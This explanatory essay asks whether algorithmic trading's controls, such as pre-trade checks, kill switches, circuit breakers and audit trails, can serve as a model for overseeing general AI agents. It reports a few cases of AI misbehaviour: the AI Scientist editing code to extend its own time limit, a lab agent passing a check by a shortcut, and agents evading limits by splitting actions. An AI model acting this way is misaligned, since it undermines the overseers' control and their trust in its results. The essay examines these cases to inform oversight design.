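# Is algorithmic trading a good model for overseeing general AI agents?

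## How trading is supervised without reviewing each order

In algorithmic trading, a program decides the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement in each. These programs place most orders on large stock markets, and nobody reviews the orders one by one. Firms test the programs beforehand and set automatic limits on the orders they can send. Regulators examine the records later.

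People outside finance have become interested in this arrangement because of AI agents. A common safeguard for an agent today is per-decision review, in which a person looks at each action, before or after the agent takes it, and can refuse or correct it. That works while the actions are few. If agents come to take more actions than people can read, something has to replace it, and trading is the usual example of a replacement. Whether trading's controls would also work for agents depends on what those controls are and what makes them work.

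### How much trading goes unread

The fullest count of US trading activity comes from the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database to which exchanges and brokers report the events in the life of each order for shares or listed options. The database took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day, according to the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails*, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, issued in April 2026. The plan for the database, approved in 2016, had allowed for 58 billion a day.

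A person reading one event per second for eight hours would read 28,800 events, so reading every event would take about 21 million people. This somewhat overstates the problem, because one order produces several events (its arrival at the broker, its routing to an exchange, its cancellation or execution) and programs that post options prices update them constantly. SEC staff calculated a median of 243.8 billion options quotes a day by March 2025, up from 8.8 billion in January 2017. Even if only one event in a thousand were worth reading, the job would still take 21,000 people every working day.

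The share of trading that is algorithmic is harder to establish. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, gives no percentage, but its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception nowadays. Goehmann's *AI and the stock market* (2025) repeats estimates of 60 to 70 per cent of trades without giving a source, so the range is a rough guide at best. Coalition Greenwich, a research firm, found a lower share among desks that trade for asset managers and other investors, which run nearly 40 per cent of their flow through algorithms.

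High-frequency trading, the fastest kind of algorithmic trading, makes up a larger or smaller share of the market depending on how it is defined and whether one counts orders or value. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* covers an early ESMA study of trading in European shares. On a narrow definition, high-frequency trading made up 24% of the value traded but 58% of the orders, and on a looser definition it made up 43% and 76%. The number of orders is the relevant measure for supervision because a reviewer would have to read each order.

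ESMA notes that some firms still require a trader to authorise orders, singly or in batches, before they go out. EU law counts this as algorithmic trading because a program has set the price, size or timing. With hundreds of billions of events a day, this kind of review can cover only a small fraction of trading.

### One order from program to penalty

Suppose a firm trades its own money using a program that sends orders to an exchange through a broker. At 10:31 one morning, the program decides to buy 500 shares of a large company at $40 each. Seven controls apply to that order, and they differ considerably in scope and speed.

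| Control | Scope | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | One program | Before the first live order, and again after each material change |
| Pre-trade checks | One order, plus running totals for the firm | A fraction of a second, before the order reaches the exchange |
| Price limits and pauses | One share, or the whole market | At once or within seconds |
| Kill switch | One program or one firm | At once, after somebody or something triggers it |
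| Audit trail | The whole market | Linked records from the next day onwards |
| Surveillance | Patterns across many orders | From the same day to months later |
| Penalties | One firm or person | Often years later |

People do most of the checking before a trading program sends an order. Under the EU's technical rules for trading firms, RTS 6, which the UK also applies, a firm must run conformance tests to show that its program works correctly with the exchange's or broker's systems. It must also run the program in a simulated market to check that it would not contribute to disorder. Finally, the firm must stress-test its capacity. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, expects its systems to cope with twice the firm's heaviest trading volume of the previous six months.

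In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten firms that trade their own money control their trading programs. It found that firms released new programs slowly and in phases. Good practice included small pilot trades, which staff scrutinised heavily. Firms often gave an established program the same review as a new one before using it in a new market, even after years of use elsewhere. At some firms, a senior manager had to approve every change, however minor.

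In algorithmic trading, people review the release of a program, and one review may cover millions of later orders. This only makes sense if the program behaves in the market roughly as it did in the test. The FCA found that some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or covered too few market conditions. ESMA also worries that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component.

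At 10:31 the order goes through pre-trade checks, which are automatic tests against set limits. These usually compare the order's price, size and value with a maximum or a permitted range, and cap the number of messages a program can send. The order is for 500 shares at $40, or $20,000 in total, so it passes. With three extra zeros on the quantity, it would come to $20 million and fail, as would a bid of $400 for a $40 share. Many firms in the FCA review ran these checks on their own servers, so that an order in breach could not leave the firm. The broker then applies its own checks, as the US market access rule requires.

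Automated pre-trade controls are the only controls that check every order before it takes effect, and no person is involved. They catch gross errors but don't assess whether buying the shares is sensible. The evidence on how well firms run them is mixed. The FCA judged them adequate at all ten firms it reviewed, though some firms hadn't recorded who was responsible for the limits, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU. They found that most firms had them, but that practices diverged and were "not always robust".

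An order can pass every check at the firm and the broker and still add to a market-wide rush to buy or sell. Exchanges therefore have their own controls. Price limits block trades too far from recent prices, and a circuit breaker automatically pauses trading when prices move past a set threshold. These controls respond to the combined effect of all firms' orders, which no single firm can see. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US markets lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes. Goehmann attributes the speed of the fall to algorithms with similar settings that kept triggering one another. Limits on order size do little to stop such a loop, because every order in it can be of ordinary size.

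Suppose a fault stops the program from recording its own purchases. It buys 500 shares, records none, and sends the order again a second later, though each order looks fine on its own. Unless a limit on the firm's total position stops the program first, the remedy is the kill switch, which cancels all of one firm's or program's open orders and blocks new ones. RTS 6 requires firms to maintain one. Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm, summarises the duty as the ability to withdraw unexecuted orders immediately. ESMA adds that a firm using an outside supplier's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

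A kill switch can cancel only unexecuted orders. The firm still owns any shares the faulty program has already bought, and has to sell them at whatever price it can get. A person or monitoring software also has to notice the fault. The switch limits how long a failure lasts, but the cost depends on how much damage the program can do before it is triggered.

If nothing goes wrong and the order is matched with a seller, settlement, the final exchange of securities and money, follows on the next business day in the US. Meanwhile, the broker and the exchange report each step to the audit trail, which uses a unique identifier to link all the events for one order.

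Regulators had no such record for the whole market in 2010. The SEC learned from that year's Flash Crash that it could not use existing data to accurately reconstruct the order books it needed to analyse the day, according to FINRA (2026), the US brokers' self-regulatory body. The SEC required a consolidated audit trail in 2012, and the exchanges reported it complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

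The audit trail does not stop any orders by itself, and it is not especially fast. An order's events originally had to be linked by noon the next day, but the SEC granted relief from that requirement in September 2025 to save money. The trail is far cheaper per record than any form of human review, though. Cloud fees for 2024 were $135 million, or less than a dollar per million events, according to a March 2026 order from the SEC (2026).

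The system is also still changing. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take the trail over from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it, with comments due by 25 January 2027. Under the proposal, which Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) summarises, firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time. A record of who acted first is of little use if the clocks disagree. In January 2026 the SEC dropped the requirement to report customers' names, addresses and dates of birth, so a regulator who wants to identify the person behind an order has to use other sources, including an older system for requesting data from brokers.

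Surveillance means searching these records for misconduct. Software raises an alert when a pattern resembles manipulation, and a person investigates. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, illustrates the value of the audit trail with the example of someone who traded ahead of an asset manager's market-moving orders. This abuse is almost impossible to detect from a single order, because a purchase of 500 shares looks the same whether or not the buyer knows that a much larger one is coming. An investigator can find it by comparing one account's trades with another's.

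This step is the closest to per-decision review. A person looks at particular trades, but only afterwards, and only at the few that software has picked out. Some firms in the FCA review also rechecked random samples of closed alerts. Others had few staff to handle a large volume of alerts, so the shortage of human attention has moved to a later stage, where a delay does less harm.

Penalties are the last step. A firm cannot pass the blame to its software or the software's vendor. If it uses a bought-in algorithm, ESMA holds it "fully and solely responsible" for compliance. Penalties are slow to arrive. In May 2024, British regulators fined Citigroup's London trading arm £61.6 million over failures in its trading controls, including those behind the Nordic crash of May 2022. A fine cannot undo a crash, but the prospect of a fine gives firms a reason to spend money on testing and limits now,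 and to that extent penalties support the earlier steps.

The firm finds out from its profits whether buying 500 shares at 10:31 was a good idea, and no supervisor asks that question at any point in the sequence.

### General AI agents

A general AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using varied tools, such as a browser, a command line, email or payments. Asked to arrange a conference trip, it might compare flights, write to a hotel, pay a deposit and file the expense form. Users and employers usually supervise such agents with a combination of approval prompts, permissions and logs. Approval prompts pause the agent before certain actions until a person agrees. Permissions set in advance which files, websites and accounts the agent can reach, and which actions need no prompt. Logs record what the agent did so that people can read it later. Approval prompts are a direct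 form of per-decision review, but they become less effective when there are many of them. A person who faces two hundred a day will tend to click through without reading, or widen the permissions until the prompts stop.

Some trading programs already resemble AI agents. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, review systems that combine a language model, memory and a connection for placing orders. They call such a system autonomous only if there is documented evidence that someone has delegated authority to it, not merely because it uses tools. When such an agent buys shares through a broker, its orders go through the same pre-trade checks as any other program's. The checks don't cover its other actions, such as sending emails or reading websites before making a decision.

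In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, Azzutti compares the EU's main provision on algorithmic trading with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. He finds the AI Act more detailed on several points, including human oversight. In the EU at least, copying the trading rules for AI agents would therefore mean starting from the less detailed text on human oversight.

### Five features and a test

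Sceptics of the comparison reply that trading has five features which most delegated work lacks:

- One measurable objective: a trading program works towards a single number, usually profit or the cost of filling an order, which the firm can calculate at any moment.
- A narrow set of possible actions: the program can place, change or cancel an order, and an order has only a handful of fields to fill in.
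- Chokepoints: every order must pass through a body, here a broker or an exchange, that can refuse or halt it.
- Quick settlement: the final exchange of securities and money follows soon after the trade, so mistakes surface early.
- A liable firm: a licensed firm answers for each order, whichever program produced it.

The features are less clear-cut than a list suggests, as the chokepoints show. The three largest exchange groups handled 45.1% of US share volume in February 2026, and 51.2% by value, according to *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026) from SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association. Some of the rest went to smaller exchanges, but much of it never reached an exchange. Cboe, one of the three groups, puts off-exchange trading at 50.6% of volume in 2025 in its *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). For about half the market, then, the body that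 can refuse an order is a broker or a broker's private venue.

A list of differences between algorithmic trading and general AI agents proves little by itself, because any two activities differ in countless ways. For instance, stock exchanges have traditionally closed at night, while an AI agent can work around the clock, but this doesn't settle whether trading is a good model for oversight. The comparison needs a way to tell which differences matter.

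The removal test is to imagine a control in a setting that lacks the feature said to support it, and ask whether the control would still work. A difference between two domains weakens the analogy only if the control depends on the feature that differs. The overnight closing of markets doesn't matter to a limit on order size, which works equally well at any hour. The narrow set of actions available in trading seems to matter more, because a size limit compares a number in the order with a number in a table. A limit on how many emails an agent sends would carry over easily, but a limit on how harmful each email can be would not, because an email contains no number to compare.

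Philosophers of science have defended the idea behind this test. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Mary Hesse separated the resemblances between two domains from the causal relations within each, and argued that an analogy supports a prediction only when the causal relations also match. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Paul Bartha asks anyone drawing an analogy to first explain how the known features produce the result in the familiar case. A difference then weakens the analogy if it removes something the explanation depends on.

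Each control has to be tested separately, because a feature of trading may be essential to one control and irrelevant to another. The kill switch needs a place where open orders wait and someone can cancel them, but it does not obviously need a single measurable objective. Penalties need someone to fine, and would work much the same if trades took a month to settle.

Testing features by removing them one at a time can also mislead. If either of two features is enough to keep a control working, removing just one won't break the control, so both look dispensable. The control will still fail in a setting that lacks both. This risk matters because most delegated work supposedly lacks all five features at once. The test also doesn't show whether somebody may build a missing feature after a control fails without it, as regulators built the audit trail after 2010.

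Some of this can be tested, because programs also trade in markets that lack some of these features. Zhu and Cai contrast listed shares, which have scheduled sessions, central order books and established rules on market access, with crypto tokens, which trade continuously across fragmented venues. If a control works for shares and fails for tokens, the missing features are the first explanation to check.

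## The case that trading is a good model for AI agents

People who defend this view point to trading as a precedent. Wellman (2023), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told the US Senate's banking committee that algorithmic trading was the first widespread use in a high-stakes field of autonomous agents, meaning AI that makes decisions without a human in the loop. If he is right, society already has some experience of letting software make high-stakes decisions without human review, though it is unclear how far that experience applies to other AI agents.

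Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Review of each trading decision ended, and programs now send most orders without it.
2. The harm from unreviewed orders stayed within bounds that society accepted.
3. Automatic limits, pauses, logs and accountable firms kept it there.
4. Engineers and regulators can build such devices for other kinds of agent.

Therefore people can stop reviewing agents' actions one by one, once the devices are in place.

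Hardly anyone defends every step of this argument. Most writers argue for one step and take the others for granted, and several also use trading as a warning. The argument requires only that the devices caused trading's good record and that they would work elsewhere, even for actions that don't resemble a share order, such as sending an email.

### Why supporters credit the automatic controls

Automated trading produces too many orders for people to review each one. Whether the harm has stayed within acceptable bounds is more debatable, but supporters point to how the bad days turned out. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, notes that the damage was confined to Knight, though it also asks what would happen if a similar error hit the whole financial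 system. After the 2010 Flash Crash, US regulators added automatic pauses and better records but did not bring back human approval of orders. They accepted the harm only in the weak sense that they let trading continue without such approval, but the argument requires no more than that.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for crediting automatic stops in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his account of the crash, quoted at length in a review of the book (Grossi, 2016), an exchange's automatic stop halted trading in a stock-index future for five seconds, after which prices steadied and soon began to recover. Bostrom stresses that the exchange had programmed the stop in advance because its designers expected that prices could move too fast for people to respond. He concludes that AI safety functions should likewise be installed beforehand and run automatically, because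 a human supervisor may be too slow.

The recovery followed the pause, but that doesn't prove the pause caused it, and one afternoon is a small sample. Still, nobody can study a market's orders in five seconds, so if the pause helped, it helped without anyone reviewing individual decisions, which is what supporters want to show.

Bostrom uses the same crash to warn that a program will keep following its instructions after the results have become absurd, when a person would notice and stop. The warning is broadly consistent with the lesson, since a program that can't recognise an absurd result needs something outside it to stop it.

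*Useful Is Not Governable*, a blog post by meelod, argues more broadly that fast, automated, high-stakes systems need operational controls in place before they fail, though AI does not need a literal circuit breaker. This version is easier to defend, because a literal circuit breaker responds to price moves and most of what agents do has no price. It is also vaguer. Almost everyone agrees that agents need some controls in advance, including people who would have a human approve every important action.

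### Taking the controls out of finance

Some devices of this kind don't depend on prices. Bostrom discusses safeguards called tripwires, which disable an AI system as soon as it does something it should never do. One is a fake internet connection that leads to a shutdown switch, so that an AI system trying to get online turns itself off. A tripwire works at machine speed and needs nobody watching, like an exchange's stop, but unlike the stop it catches only the forbidden acts that its designers thought of, and only if the system doesn't recognise the trap.

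The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain also starts from the 2010 crash. In *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (2024), a podcast interview with Kevin Frazier, he adds an example from Amazon, where two sellers listed the same used book. The first apparently set its price at 99% of the second's. The second set its price at about 130% of the first's, probably because it had no copy and would have had to buy the first seller's to fill an order. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.29 each round, and the more expensive copy reached about $2.4 million. At that rate, a book that started at $20 would reach that price in about 46 rounds.

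Zittrain tells the story as a warning about automated systems that nobody oversees as a whole, but it also supports the case for trading's controls. A rule against listing a used book above $500 would have ended the spiral in the thirteenth round, without anyone reading the listings. Exchanges use price limits like this, and one would have worked here even though the business had no exchange-style supervision. The example is a favourable one, though, because the problem was a number.

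Zittrain's main proposal for agents comes from the internet rather than from finance. Each packet of data carries a counter called "time to live", which falls by one whenever a router passes the packet on. Routers discard any packet whose counter reaches zero, so a misdirected packet can't circulate forever. Zittrain suggests that an agent should likewise stop after a set number of steps until a person restarts it. He also proposes that agents carry labels, and that the law encourage this by capping the liability of those who use the labels.

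The step counter is attractive because the internet has no central exchange. Thousands of independently run routers apply the same rule, so a control can spread through a shared standard even where no single body sees all the traffic. But a step count measures persistence and is a poor guide to harm, since an agent can send a ruinous email on its second step. An agent could also evade the limit by handing its task to a new agent with a fresh counter, unless the standard made the new agent inherit the old count.

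Trading is also worth studying, according to Wellman, because its programs may not stay simple. The slides *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016) describe a program built for arbitrage, which means profiting from different prices for the same asset in different markets. At the lowest level of initiative, the program only searches for these differences. A more aggressive program tries to widen them, for example by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders with the intent to cancel them. Beyond that, a program might create new opportunities by inventing financial instruments, and at the extreme it might maliciously subvert markets.

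A trading program with a narrow goal may find a wide range of ways to pursue it, which partly answers the complaint that such programs are too limited to teach anything about general agents. Research led by Megan Shearer in Wellman's group showed that a trading algorithm could learn to manipulate a market without being told to, according to Michigan Engineering (2023). Wellman pointed out that much of the law on manipulation depends on intent, and that it is unclear how the law applies to such an algorithm.

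Wellman and a co-author have explicitly treated trading agents as a case study for regulating autonomous agents in general. The case study covers gaps in law and enforcement as well as what automation achieved, so it doesn't present trading as a finished success. Wellman expects the gaps to matter more as agents become able to take more initiative. He proposes public programs that hunt for the same opportunities as private ones but never trade, so that people learn early what the private ones might be finding. This remedy would carry over easily to general agents. A regulator could run its own agents to learn which loopholes others are likely to exploit.

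### Building what agents lack

Sceptics object that agents have no exchange to pass through and often no identified owner. Some proponents of the trading model accept this and propose building an exchange for agents and giving each agent an identified owner.

The most detailed plan is in *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They worry about large groups of agents that can do together what none could do alone, and they propose that such agents deal with one another inside a controlled market, separated from the open internet and from real financial systems. Agents would reach outside data only through vetted gateways, which would serve as an artificial chokepoint.

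The plan also has substitutes for most of trading's other features. Each agent would have an identity tied to a verified legal owner. It would register for a role, such as data analyst, which would narrow its possible actions by limiting the tools and databases it could use. In place of trading's single measurable objective, a contract written in code would set the terms of each task and withhold payment if the work failed a check. Code cannot grade complicated work, so an "AI judge" would pass or fail it. That leaves the difficulty of grading with the judges, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that the judges would need strict testing and protection against manipulation.

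The plan has no exact substitute for quick settlement. A separate proposal, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), offers rollbacks as a partial substitute. These are shared systems for voiding or undoing an agent's actions.

The circuit breakers in the DeepMind plan are tiered. Software would monitor the market for signs of trouble, such as a jump in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, or a burst of newly made tools. Suppose 10,000 companies use agents to buy packaging, and a false report of a cardboard shortage spreads. Every agent doubles its order and asks ten sellers for quotes instead of one. Each order is within its own company's limits, but traffic rises tenfold. The breaker would respond locally at first, by raising the cost of each transaction or capping the rate of requests from the busiest agents. If the surge spread, it could pause all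 non-essential agent activity. It would also pass the anomaly on for analysis, and full operation would resume only after the overseers had identified and, if necessary, contained it.

People would still review things under this arrangement, but they would review incidents. That is close to the way trading uses human attention.

Stock exchanges publish the price moves that trigger a pause, but Tomašev and colleagues would keep the triggers in their plan secret, because capable agents would probably learn to stay just below a known threshold. This secrecy would also prevent an honest company from testing beforehand whether its own agents were likely to set off a halt.

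Supporters could also borrow the idea of delaying transactions. Wellman has argued since 2009 for markets that trade once a second instead of continuously. Orders that arrive within the second stay hidden until the market matches them together, so a trader gains nothing by being a millionth of a second faster. A marketplace for agents could collect their requests in the same way, which would slow down chain reactions and give monitoring software time to look at the whole batch. The DeepMind team instead suggests slowing agents with a tiny tax on each interaction between them, modelled on proposed taxes on financial transactions. They say the tax would have its own risks and downsides.

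How much of this anyone can build depends on who controls the environment the agents operate in. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority. As control becomes more dispersed, the organisation deploying an agent can put fewer safeguards in place itself and depends more on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action.

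Stock trading is a shared environment in which competing firms accept common rules in order to trade. The case for using it as a model is therefore strongest for agents inside one company or on one marketplace, where the operator can impose limits and exclude anyone who refuses them. The case is much weaker for agents operating on the open web.

### What exists so far

Developers already use simple versions of several of these controls, mostly within a single product or company. The versions that would span many companies are largely proposals.

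| Control | In use | Proposed for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Caps on one agent's steps or requests | A step counter that all networks respect |
| Pauses | Automatic halts on exchanges | Tiered breakers for a whole market of agents |
| Logs | Records kept by one user or company | A shared ledger that nobody can alter |
| Stops | Shutting down one agent | Stopping an agent and all the work it has passed to others |

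Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice. Their tiered circuit breaker has no track record comparable to that of trading pauses on exchanges, so the evidence for it is mostly the analogy to trading.

Even in finance, regulators are unsure that existing controls will be enough for newer systems. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that autonomous agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all reacted to a signal in the same way. The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) reports that her concern was with agents that pursue goals, not with older trading algorithms. According to Computer Weekly, the UK authorities are considering whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models. Supporters can fairly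 say that regulators are again considering the same kinds of tools. But if trading's present controls don't clearly cover AI agents that trade, they offer little assurance for agents that do everything else.

### What the view must show

The DeepMind plan, the fullest attempt to build trading-style controls for agents, would still have people verify each output, including financial transactions, messages and the running of code, before it affects the real world. The team concedes that the volume of outputs could make this infeasible, and that a capable system might manipulate the people doing the checking. To show that trading is a good model, supporters have to show that automatic controls can handle outputs leaving the market as well as activity inside it.

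Supporters of the model also have to show that controls such as pauses, rather than features peculiar to trading, produced trading's record. A pause is easy to impose when every order for a contract goes to one exchange. But if an agent can email a supplier directly, its owner can bypass any marketplace, and someone needs both the power and a reason to stop that.

A company could test part of this by letting agents buy, sell and correspond through a shared marketplace with approval prompts switched off, deliberately introducing faults, and measuring the outside damage done before the automatic controls stopped it. Runaway ordering would be easy to detect because it causes a surge. It would be harder to detect a single message, sent at an ordinary time and rate, that gives a customer's medical records to the wrong person.

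## The case that trading is a special case

None of trading's controls would catch a message like that. It doesn't pass through an exchange, and nobody can take it back once the wrong person has read it. Sceptics think much of what general agents do is more like sending that message than placing a share order. In their view, automatic controls worked in trading because the setting suited them, and a company that gives its agents limits and a kill switch copies those controls without the conditions that made them work.

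Unlike some other critics, proponents of this view accept that the controls work in trading, and they see them as a system whose parts depend on one another. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes trading's oversight as nested layers, from circuit breakers that act within milliseconds to daily risk reviews and quarterly governance updates. A crude limit is tolerable in such a system because another layer may catch what it misses, but someone who borrows only the limit for AI agents doesn't get that backup.

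Trading programs also have less discretion than general agents. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of AI agents in a biology laboratory, distinguishes between delegating an action and delegating discretion, meaning the judgement about how to do a task. A firm that runs a conventional trading program has mostly settled the strategy in advance, whereas the user of a general agent states a goal and lets the agent choose the method.

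Trading's controls may fit AI agents poorly even when the agents trade. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) reports that US and EU rules assume algorithms carry out predefined strategies under close human supervision. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on managing model risk in April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI out of the new version's scope as novel and rapidly evolving. The exclusion suggests that the regulators were unwilling to assume the older methods work for agents, though it doesn't show that those methods fail.

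### What each control seems to need

The removal test gives a first guess at which features of trading each control depends on. The pairings below are hypotheses based on how the controls work in trading. Testing them requires evidence from settings that lack those features.

| Control | What it appears to need | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | One measurable objective, a narrow set of actions, and a program that stays as tested | Testers need a score to judge by, few enough kinds of action to simulate, and some assurance that the results will still hold next month. |
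| Pre-trade checks | A narrow set of actions and a chokepoint | The check compares a few fields with set limits, and it protects nobody if orders can go around it. |
| Loss limits | One measurable objective | The firm has to add up good and bad results in one unit, such as dollars. |
| Circuit breakers | A chokepoint and a public price | The exchange needs a number that signals trouble and the power to stop everyone at once. |
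| Kill switch | A chokepoint and a narrow set of actions | Open orders wait where someone can cancel them, and a program that only places orders leaves little else half done. |
| Cancelling completed trades | A delay before settlement | It is easier to void a trade before the shares and money have changed hands. |
| Audit trail and surveillance | A narrow set of actions and chokepoints | Software can easily compare records in one format, and brokers and exchanges see the orders they have to report. |
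| Penalties | A liable firm | A regulator needs someone to fine. |

The sceptics' list of five features omits two of these needs. A circuit breaker needs a public price to respond to, separate from any one program's private objective. Testing needs a program that doesn't change afterwards, and *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* points out that systems that keep learning may behave differently from one day to the next. An agent could therefore have all five features and still stop behaving as it did when tested.

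The row on cancelling trades is also in tension with the claim that quick settlement makes trading easy to oversee. Quick settlement reveals mistakes early, but instant settlement would leave no time to void a trade. If both effects are real, a short delay before settlement is best.

The chokepoint in the second row does two jobs, one of which looks much easier to copy than the other. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) notes that the US market access rule requires a broker to keep its pre-trade checks, including credit and capital limits, under its "direct and exclusive control". A trading program therefore can't change its own limits. Some agents have been able to try. In 2024 Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments automatically, with a time limit on each experiment. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend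 the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

A company can prevent this by enforcing the limit on a machine that the agent can't reach. Routing every action through that machine is harder, especially if the agent has a browser and can use thousands of outside services.

### The 2016 exchange about trusting machines with money

In a 2016 online discussion, a startup founder argued that companies would not put a general AI in charge of important decisions, because the people who approved it would have to answer for the losses. A restaurant can go back to paying a worker if its burger-flipping machine fails, but a company that follows a machine's bad strategy may lose hundreds of millions of dollars and find out only after the strategy has played out.

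Those who see trading as a special case argued that people watch trading programs carefully and that separate risk systems limit what the programs can do. They were replying to people who offered algorithmic trading as a counterexample because firms already trusted programs with enormous sums, despite losses like Knight Capital's.

Those risk systems are also software, which raises the question of whether machines are still in charge. Defenders of the special case thought the kind of software mattered, because a rule that rejects any trade above a certain size is a single comparison that anybody can read and check. Their opponents answered that a clever program would split a forbidden trade into two permitted ones.

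A trading program can get around a limit on order size by splitting a large order into smaller ones, but a cap on the firm's total position is a simple remedy. If a firm caps single orders at $1 million and its total position at $5 million, a program that splits up a $10 million purchase will still hit the second cap. This works because the sizes of the orders can be added together. An agent can also split one harmful act into small ones, such as by leaking a confidential report over ten emails, but counting the emails doesn't reveal what they contain together.

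The most damaging argument against trading as a precedent may be one from a participant in the discussion, who said that in most trading systems of the time, the sophisticated part only predicted prices. Simpler code turned the predictions into orders, and the predictor did not represent trades, dollars or position limits. If that is right, trading's long record mostly concerns sophisticated forecasts with plain software between them and the market, and it is much weaker evidence about AI that chooses its own actions. However, the description was informal, and some newer trading agents do choose their own trades.

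### Knowing when to press the switch

In *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of how the EU's AI Act applies to agents, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that two familiar emergency tools, kill switches and rollbacks, will be effective. A kill switch, in their sense, shuts a system down when certain events occur. Somebody has to specify those events in advance, which will often be impossible when an agent works alone in unfamiliar situations. A rollback requires a clearly defined safe state and reversible actions.

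The AI Act appears to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues call this naive because it relies on both assumptions. They also find that the Act requires providers to design oversight measures but places only minimal duties on the companies using the systems to put those measures into practice.

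The argument is strong against automatic switches but weaker against manual ones, because a person can stop an agent for a reason that nobody wrote down beforehand. But as Passi and Singh put it, a pause button helps only if the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. They describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log ran to 7,230 words. Reading it would take about half an hour, which is probably longer than a person with a list and a map would need to answer the question.

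Trading firms face the same problem of unforeseen faults, but they can use a single measure, lost money, to detect them. Suppose a firm halts any program that loses $100,000 in a day. The firm doesn't need to predict whether the cause will be a programming error, a bad price feed or a typing mistake, because each eventually leads to a loss. It only has to set the loss limit in advance. Without such a measure, an agent's owner has to anticipate every kind of harm and set a separate trigger for each.

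Gardhouse and colleagues' opening example shows where this shortcut is useful and where it fails. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a profit. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. A loss limit of $200 would have ended that run early. But Claude also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and tried to contact Anthropic's security team when told it was a computer program. Running a vending machine is a narrow job with a clear financial goal, yet a loss limit would have missed both of these acts because neither cost any money.

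An agent can also get a good score by a bad method. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off, but it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. This is a weaker point for the sceptics, because trading has the same problem. A program can profit by manipulating prices, which is why regulators need surveillance as well as loss limits.

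### Who can call a pause

A circuit breaker needs somebody with power over everyone taking part. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, has made this point by comparing markets with war. In both, rivals automate to react faster, and each one's speed pressures the others to keep up. This has caused flash crashes in markets, and Scharre fears a "flash war" that escalates before people can intervene.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) explains that circuit breakers are hard to copy between countries because a financial regulator can force competitors to cooperate, while states have no authority above them and would have to arrange any cooperation themselves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that there is no good way to call a timeout in war. Some military orders also can't be expressed as limits on price or size. Scharre noted that soldiers can follow an ambiguous order, such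 as to defend themselves without starting a war, but he was unsure whether AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggests that the circuit breakers introduced after the 2010 crash offer a promising approach for military AI. But an exchange stops all trading in a share at the same moment, so no trader is put at a disadvantage by stopping. An army could build automatic pauses into its own systems, but if it paused alone, its enemy could keep firing. A joint pause would require each side to trust that the other had really stopped.

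War is an extreme case, however, and most agents will work for companies that answer to a government. The authority to order a pause usually exists in commerce, or a legislature could create it, but there is no mechanism for carrying it out. IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025) gives the example of a retailer whose agents respond to news about tariffs by ordering twelve months of stock through an online marketplace. Prices could jump as demand surged, and such marketplaces have no circuit breakers, according to the person who proposed the example. A marketplace's operator could add one. Scharre's comparison is therefore a serious objection to copying circuit breakers in war, but in commerce it mainly shows that people would have to build them.

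### Narrow agents and open-ended agents

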